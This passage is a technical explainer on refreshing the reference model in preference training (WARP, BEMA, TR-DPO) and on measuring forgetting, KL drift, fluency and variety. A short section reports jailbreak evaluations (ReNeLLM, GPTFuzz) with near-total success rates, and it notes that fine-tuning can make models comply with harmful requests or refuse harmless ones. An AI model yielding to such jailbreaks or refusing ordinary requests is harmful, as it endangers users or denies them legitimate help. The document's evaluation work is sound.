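The merging stage uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the distance the policies have moved. Ramé and colleagues found that separately trained policies move in nearly perpendicular directions. If each has moved a distance of 1, a plain average of their weights lies only 0.71 from the start, so averaging undoes some of the training. Spherical interpolation multiplies each movement by 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the distance to 1. In the experiments, it gave a higher reward than either original policy, with a slightly higher KL divergence. Plain averaging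 lowered the divergence but raised the reward less.

The third stage, a policy reset, reduces KL proportionally more than it reduces reward. For small movements, KL grows with the square of distance, so keeping 30% of the movement leaves about 9% of the KL. If reward grew in proportion to distance, 30% of the gain would remain. An early checkpoint from a run that moved in a straight line would give the same tradeoff. But the interpolated models earned more reward at a given KL than checkpoints from the actual runs, so merging and interpolation improved on simply stopping training early.

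Ramé and colleagues tested the EMA anchor on its own by training Gemma 7B, Google's open model, with REINFORCE. With the starting model as the reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps. With the EMA anchor at β = 0.1, the reward kept rising and passed both fixed-reference runs, although the fixed-reference run at β = 0.01 matched it while divergence was low. The paper gives the mixing weight as 0.01 in its general set-up but 0.1 for this experiment, which correspond to spans of 100 and 10 updates.

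They describe the anchor's effect as automatic annealing, meaning that the penalty starts out tight and gradually relaxes. In the linear analysis above, the pull starts at zero, grows and then levels off, so it relaxes only relative to a fixed reference, whose pull keeps growing as the policy moves away. They also suggest that the penalty trains the policy to imitate a good teacher, because averaged weights often make a better model than the latest weights.

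The rewards in these plots come from the same reward model that trained the policies. Ramé and colleagues had no stronger model to use as an independent judge, and they acknowledge that theirs is accurate only near the starting model. They therefore also compared their policies' responses side by side with those of Mistral's models. A response gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points for being better, depending on the margin, and lost the same amount for being worse.

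| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EMA anchor alone | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first iteration | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third iteration | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth iteration | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Training with the moving-average reference alone did no better than Google's existing release. The rest of the improvement came from merging policies and repeating the process, but by the end of the third iteration, the two policies had trained for 46,000 steps in total, compared with 9,000 for a single run. The comparison also lacks a run with a fixed reference, so it doesn't show how much the moving average contributed to response quality.

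The third iteration beat Gemma 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks tested. It scored 66.8 versus 55.6 on GSM8K, 31.0 versus 25.6 on MATH, and 45.4 versus 39.0 on the coding test MBPP, but only 57.6 versus 56.4 on MMLU. Because Google trained Gemma 1.1 separately, these gaps reflect differences between the entire training recipes.

When Zhang and Ba later tested WARP on their search task, it averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. They blame WARP's practice of subtracting a single penalty for the whole response from the reward, which means each token is also penalized for the divergence of every later token. GRPO penalizes each token only for its own divergence. WARP's approach adds a lot of noise in long responses. If each token's log-ratio varies randomly by 0.1, the sum over 1,000 later tokens varies by about 3.2. But WARP also differs from GRPO in its learning algorithm, its merging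 and its return towards the initial weights, so the low score doesn't show that the form of the penalty was responsible.

Weight averaging can also produce a better reference that stays fixed during training. In *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, Chegini and colleagues (2024) use an average of fine-tuned models as the reference. They report higher rewards than PPO on three models of two to seven billion parameters, and attribute this to the averaged reference letting the policy move further without becoming unstable.

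### BEMA as a DPO reference

TRL offers BEMA, a corrected moving average, for updating a DPO reference. Block and Zhang (2025) introduced it in *EMA Without the Lag* to get a better final model from noisy training. An ordinary moving average smooths out the noise but lags behind the current weights because it includes old ones. BEMA corrects this lag by adding back part of the distance the weights have moved during training.

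The correction comes from a simple model of training. Suppose the weights move towards an optimum θ\*, at a speed equal to A times the remaining distance, plus noise. Over a time T, the total movement is then about AT(θ\* − θ̄), where θ̄ is the average position along the way. Rearranging gives an estimate of the optimum:

$$\theta^*\approx\bar\theta+\frac{\theta_T-\theta_0}{AT}$$

In a language model, A is a matrix far too large to compute, so BEMA replaces 1/(AT) with a number a_t that shrinks during training:

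$$\theta_{\text{BEMA}}=\text{EMA}_t+a_t(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model* lists these settings:

| Setting | Default | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `update_ref_model` | False | Turns reference updates on |
| `update_freq` | 400 | Steps between updates of the average |
| `ref_model_update_freq` | 400 | Steps between copies into the reference |
| `ema_power` | 0.5 | Sets the average's mixing weight, (10 + t)^(−0.5) |
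| `bias_power` | 0.2 | Sets the correction, a_t = (10 + t)^(−0.2) |
| `lag` | 10 | The 10 in both formulas |

With these defaults, the reference doesn't follow the policy closely. At step 400, the mixing weight is 0.05 and the correction is 0.30, so the first update places the reference 35% of the way from the starting model to the policy. If the policy keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, that figure falls to 32% after the second update and 29% after the tenth. The reference's distance behind the policy grows throughout the run, whereas an ordinary EMA with constant decay settles a fixed number of updates behind.

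The reference rarely changes in a short run. In a 478-step epoch of UltraFeedback, for example, it changes only once, at step 400. To update it more often, a developer has to lower both intervals, because lowering only `ref_model_update_freq` would copy the same average into the reference several times.

The documentation has also been wrong about how to switch the correction off. The page on reference updates advises setting `bias_power` to 0, but by the formula that sets a_t to 1, its largest value at the default settings, and puts the reference beyond the policy in the direction of training. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* correctly advises a large value, such as 8. Setting `ema_power` to 0 makes the average equal to the current policy, so the correction again pushes the reference past it. Hugging Face's *Experimental Features* lists the reference-updating version among features that may change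 or disappear in any release.

The evidence for BEMA comes from supervised fine-tuning of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, where Block and Zhang evaluated the averaged weights themselves instead of using them as a reference. On a Qwen model, BEMA beat both ordinary training and a plain EMA on reading comprehension, school mathematics and high-school knowledge questions. The best results on these tests came with an `ema_power` of 0.5. With a `bias_power` of 0.2, BEMA beat a plain EMA on all three, but lowering it to 0.1, which strengthens the correction, made performance on the reading test collapse. More frequent updates lowered the training loss faster but sometimes caused overfitting.

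Lag in a moving average is a defect if the average will be the final model, but a reference needs it, because the penalty acts on the gap between the reference and the policy. With no lag, the policy would be unconstrained. TRL's defaults do leave a large gap, but keeping the starting model as the reference and lowering β might have much the same effect. If the reference stays about 30% of the way from the starting model to the policy, the penalty acts on the remaining 70% of the distance, which is roughly equivalent to lowering β by 30%. A developer trying BEMA in DPO should therefore compare it with a plain run at that lower β.

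## Checking what the model has kept

Very few experiments have tested whether a moving reference helps or harms abilities that preference training doesn't target. Elastic Reset's clearest retention results come from a translation game, NVIDIA tested ProRL only on the kinds of task it trained on, and WARP's benchmark scores compare whole training recipes rather than the moving reference alone. The most direct evidence is in the appendices of the TR-DPO paper, where models trained with fixed and moving references score about the same on general benchmarks. These scores are too coarse to rule out losses of a few points, so a developer who depends on a particular ability has to measure it.

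Five measurements cover most of what can go wrong: KL divergence from the starting model, fluency, performance on benchmarks the training didn't target, variety of answers, and safety behaviour. Each misses some damage that another can detect.

### KL divergence from the starting model

A developer who updates the reference model should keep a copy of the starting model for measurement, even if training never uses it again, because the logged KL reflects only recent changes to the model.

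The total KL from the starting model can differ from the sum of the KLs for each stage because, for small movements, KL grows with the square of distance. Suppose a run has ten stages, and each ends at a KL of 0.5 from its own reference, for a sum of 5. If every stage moves the weights in an unrelated direction, the total is also about 5. If all ten move the same distance in the same direction, it is about 50. Comparing the total with the sum therefore shows whether something is pushing the policy steadily one way, which could be the intended improvement or a consistent error in the reward.

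The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The usual RLHF penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it barely reflects what the policy has stopped writing. If the starting model answers half the time in prose and half in bullet points, and the policy uses prose 99.9% of the time, KL(π_θ‖π₀) is 0.69 and KL(π₀‖π_θ) is 2.8. As bullet points become even rarer, the first can hardly rise further, while the second keeps growing.

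The second direction is also convenient to track because the developer can sample responses from the starting model once, store their log-probabilities, and score the same responses with each new checkpoint. Reporting KL per token as well as per response is useful because a policy that writes longer answers can accumulate more KL without changing more at each token.

### Does forgetting follow KL?

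Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that KL divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting, even when measured only on the new task's prompts. Their cleanest evidence comes from a small image network that they trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies could solve the task perfectly.

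The loss of accuracy on clothing followed the same curve for supervised and reinforcement learning runs when plotted against KL(π₀‖π_θ). The curve explained 96% of the variation, compared with 93% for KL(π_θ‖π₀) and at most 58% for any measure of how far the weights had moved. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels required the least KL. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the KL than on the algorithm.

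They then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. In these experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

This suggests that policies trained with a moving reference may forget more, since they often finish further from the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that TR-DPO's higher quality scores come at higher KL, but those scores were for dialogue, the task they were training. A policy can improve at dialogue and forget more of everything else, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The TR-DPO experiments can't show how drift relates to forgetting, because they measured KL on Pythia and general benchmarks on Llama 3.

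How serious the problem is may depend on the kind of reward. If answers are either right or wrong, the target of repeated exact refreshes approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers. If the starting model answers a prompt correctly a quarter of the time, KL(π_θ‖π₀) on that prompt can't exceed ln 4, about 1.4, after any number of refreshes. A learned reward model gives almost every response a different score, so the target narrows to the single highest-scoring one. If the starting model gave that response a probability of e^(−50), the KL approaches 50. Refreshing should therefore reduce retention less when a program can check the answers, but this prediction assumes ideal training and still needs a test.

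The source of the training responses may also matter. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, methods that trained on the policy's own responses drifted less than those that used a fixed set. SimPO, a relative of DPO, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute the low forgetting they found in GRPO to training on the policy's own responses. Removing the KL penalty (β = 0.05) made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Together these results suggest that loosening the constraint is riskier in DPO on fixed pairs than in reinforcement learning.

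The link between KL and forgetting is also less reliable than the image experiment implies. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between them on one dataset. On another, higher KL often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation rests on only six results, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant.

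To test how reference updates affect forgetting, a developer could train with fixed and moving references at several values of β, then plot the drop in benchmark scores against KL from the starting model. If all the runs fall on one curve, a moving reference affects forgetting only through how far the policy drifts. If the runs with a moving reference show smaller drops at the same KL, it preserves something that KL doesn't measure.

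### Fluency

Perplexity under a separate language model detects broken grammar, but a response that repeats the same sentence can still score extremely well, because repetition is easy to predict. Perplexity also fails to detect fluent but meaningless text.

A model can repeat itself more often while its general benchmark scores barely change. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), 2.8% of answers from the best checkpoint repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, compared with 14% from the final checkpoint. Yet the paper reports that preference training lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by no more than the measurement error of ±0.5. Half of the training data was general preference data, which probably helped protect those scores.

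A developer should count repeated and unfinished responses, track response length, and read some responses for meaning. These checks work best on prompts from both inside and outside the training set.

### Untargeted benchmarks

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that the same training can improve one ability while harming others. They trained a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to every prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell. A developer who tested only common sense halfway through training would have missed the losses in reading comprehension and translation.

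They also compared ways to preserve the model's other abilities, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and a moving average based on Noukhovitch and colleagues' work. All of these reduced reward somewhat. A stronger KL penalty in PPO also helped preserve abilities, but mixing the starting and trained weights after training gave a better tradeoff. Mixing is a useful control because it needs no new training run, and there is little reason to use a complicated reference schedule that can't beat it.

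The TR-DPO paper uses MixEval, which combines questions from many older benchmarks, to test abilities that preference training did not target. Before preference training, the Llama 3 Base model averaged 64.76 and the Llama 3 Instruct model averaged 74.65. The table shows the averages afterward.

| Method | Base, fixed | Base, soft | Base, hard | Instruct, fixed | Instruct, soft | Instruct, hard |
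|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.16 | 71.06 | 71.25 | 75.66 | 76.11 | 75.71 |
| IPO | 70.91 | 70.76 | 71.31 | 75.66 | 75.96 | 75.81 |
| KTO | 71.35 | 71.46 | 71.61 | 76.05 | 75.21 | 75.51 |

Updating the reference changed the average by between −0.84 and +0.45 points compared with keeping it fixed. The mean change over all twelve comparisons was less than 0.02 points. These results show no sign that updating the reference damages or protects general ability.

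The averages rose partly because the models became better at answering in the expected way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, the Base model went from 32.8 to at least 60 under every method. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this gain came from similar instructions in the preference data. Such gains can hide lost knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all nine trained Instruct models scored between 38.4 and 41.6, below the starting model's 44.9.

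Even that fall is uncertain, because the scores are consistent with a set of only 185 questions, which gives the starting model's score a standard error of 3.7 points. All nine comparisons use that same starting score, so if it was high by chance, every trained model would look worse. On two other parts of MixEval, GPQA and WinoGrande, every score is 0, 25 or 50, which suggests that each part has four questions. The paper suggests that declines on them reflect a loss of factual recall, but the typical decline is a single question.

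Accuracy also leaves out much of what users notice. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. It gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness. Their evaluation suite has 28 benchmarks and about 19,300 questions, covering rephrased questions, long documents, tool use and later turns in a conversation. Across seven models, DPO caused less harm than instruction tuning and could restore some of what instruction tuning had damaged. Preference training therefore doesn't always reduce general ability, which is another reason to compare every schedule with the starting model and not only with another trained model.

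### Variety of answers

Self-BLEU compares each of a model's responses with the others, so a higher score means the responses share more wording. Gorbatovski and colleagues used it to compare quality at equal variety and found that updated references did better. They also found that lowering β reduced variety under DPO, IPO and KTO.

The comparison matches runs with different values of β, so it doesn't show that a developer can turn on reference updates and keep responses equally varied. If updates move the policy further from the starting model at the same β, responses will probably become more alike unless the developer also raises β.

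Self-BLEU compares wording, not ideas, so five explanations that make the same argument in different words score as varied, and so does gibberish. The score also depends on temperature and other sampling settings, so these have to stay the same for every checkpoint. For mathematics, counting distinct correct methods or measuring pass@N is more informative.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

During fine-tuning, a policy can start to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. To test a model's willingness to answer, Thede and colleagues use harmless prompts, unsafe prompts, and prompts that lack necessary information. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets in their tests of forgetting because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour.

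Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their models with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. One attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded on every prompt against all nine models. GPTFuzz, another attack, varies a set of prompt templates. The table shows the percentage of questions on which its single best template succeeded.

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
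| DPO | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| IPO | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| KTO | 99 | 96 | 94 |

These results provide almost no evidence about retention. They don't include the starting model, and the attacks succeed so often that further damage couldn't be detected. Small differences between methods aren't meaningful either. For TR-DPO with soft updates, the best template succeeded on 99% of questions, but the best five together succeeded on only 98%. The best five include the best one, so the lower figure must come from noisy measurements or an error in the table.

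A test of retention should include harmful requests that the starting model usually refuses, written plainly and without a jailbreak. It should also include harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about killing a computer process, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

### A moving anchor in visual training

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) is a rare test of how the choice of anchor affects retention, although it concerns images. A model learns a series of visual tasks and receives an extra reward for staying close to an anchor policy. The paper compares four anchors on image classification (ImageNet-R) and object detection (COCO).

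| Anchor | Classification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after the previous task | 85.92 | 19.31 |
| Moving average of earlier policies | 84.86 | 18.61 |
| Policy after the first task | 83.88 | 17.34 |
| Pretrained model | 82.68 | 16.88 |

The most recent anchor did best, and the oldest, the pretrained model, did worst. The pretrained model's result is unsurprising, because the scores measure tasks learned during the series, and it had not yet learned any of them. Preference training usually puts at risk abilities that the starting model already has, and for these the order could be the reverse. An anchor can only protect an ability it still has, so a developer should test a policy before copying it into the reference.

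### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 68%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of questions for each model is about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This comes to about 8,400 questions per model if each model answers a separate random sample.

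Giving both models the same questions reduces the number, because only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a change. If D is the share of such questions, the requirement is about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,D}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If D is 10%, for example because the new model loses 6% of the answers and gains 4%, about 2,000 shared questions are enough. If D is 20%, the developer needs about 3,900. The developer has to save the result for every question, because D can't be calculated from the overall scores.

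Many published retention tests do not meet this standard. Shu and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K with several methods, running each method once, and measured changes on four other benchmarks.

| Method | PIQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | RACE-high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.87 | −1.24 | −2.05 | +5.08 | +0.23 |
| GRPO | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.93 | +1.01 | −0.31 |

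The full WinoGrande validation set has 1,267 questions. If the models before and after GRPO disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.9 points, about as large as the reported loss. The average across the four benchmarks is also misleading, because it favours supervised fine-tuning, which lost more than GRPO on three of them but gained five points on reading comprehension.

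Adding questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two schedules' averages, with three runs each, has a standard error of about 0.8 points, however many questions there are. Adding benchmarks also produces more false alarms, since 20 tests at the 5% level will show one change on average even when nothing has changed. The developer should choose the most important abilities, and the largest acceptable loss on each, before looking at the results.

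### Comparing schedules fairly

Looking only at final checkpoints mixes up the schedule, the amount of training and the strength of the penalty. Three comparisons separate them:

| Keep equal | What the comparison tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Which schedule loses fewer abilities for the same improvement | A proxy reward that both policies exploit |
| KL from the starting model | Whether a schedule makes the same amount of drift less harmful | Different changes can have the same KL |
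| Compute | Which schedule makes the best use of the budget | More tuning for one schedule than another |

A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Train with a fixed reference at several values of β, including some well below the current setting.
2. Train with the moving reference, also at several values of β, and give both schedules the same tuning budget.
3. Save about ten checkpoints per run. For policy resets, save one just before and one just after each reset.
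4. Score the checkpoints with a judge that played no part in training, and take all five measurements.
5. Mix the final fixed-reference policy with the starting model in several proportions, and score the mixtures too.
6. Repeat the best version of each schedule with at least three random seeds, and judge the final result on questions that played no part in choosing it.

The lower values of β in the first step are essential because refreshing the reference also loosens the constraint. Suppose a fixed reference gives a win rate of 60%, a KL of 8 and a benchmark score of 70, while refreshing gives 65%, 20 and 68. Refreshing has raised the win rate by five points and lowered the benchmark score by two, but a lower β might do the same. If a fixed reference with a lower β also reaches 65% at a KL of 20 and a score of 68, refreshing has added nothing. If it reaches only 62% at that KL and score,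 refreshing has produced a better policy for the same drop in benchmark score.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while benchmarks fall | Overoptimization, or forgetting alongside real improvement | Check true quality with an independent judge. If it has fallen, return to an earlier checkpoint and fix the reward or raise β. If it has risen, try adding general data or mixing in the starting weights. |
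| KL from the starting model grows after every refresh while the logged KL stays low | The reference is following a steady push on the policy | Find out what is changing. Refresh less often, raise β, or add a second penalty towards the starting model. |
| KL(π₀‖π_θ) rises much faster than KL(π_θ‖π₀) | The policy is abandoning some kinds of response | Compare variety with the starting model's, and don't refresh until it recovers. |
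| Perplexity improves while more responses reach the length limit | Repetition | Return to a checkpoint from before the repetition began, and use that one for the next refresh. |
| First attempts improve, but the chance of success in many attempts falls | Loss of variety | Raise β or stop earlier. |
| The policy complies with more harmful requests, or refuses more harmless ones | The preference data rewards the change or doesn't cover safety | Add safety examples of both kinds, and keep a penalty towards the starting model. |
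| In PPO, responses suddenly become short, unfinished or unhelpful refusals, and reward drops | Collapse of the policy, often with a rising value-function loss | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with a new value function. Lin and colleagues went back three iterations and reached a much higher reward, though training often collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations. |
| Benchmark scores change between measurements just before and just after a reference refresh | Sampling noise or a software error, because a refresh doesn't change the policy | Repeat the test with fixed sampling settings, and check that the program copied the weights in the right direction. |
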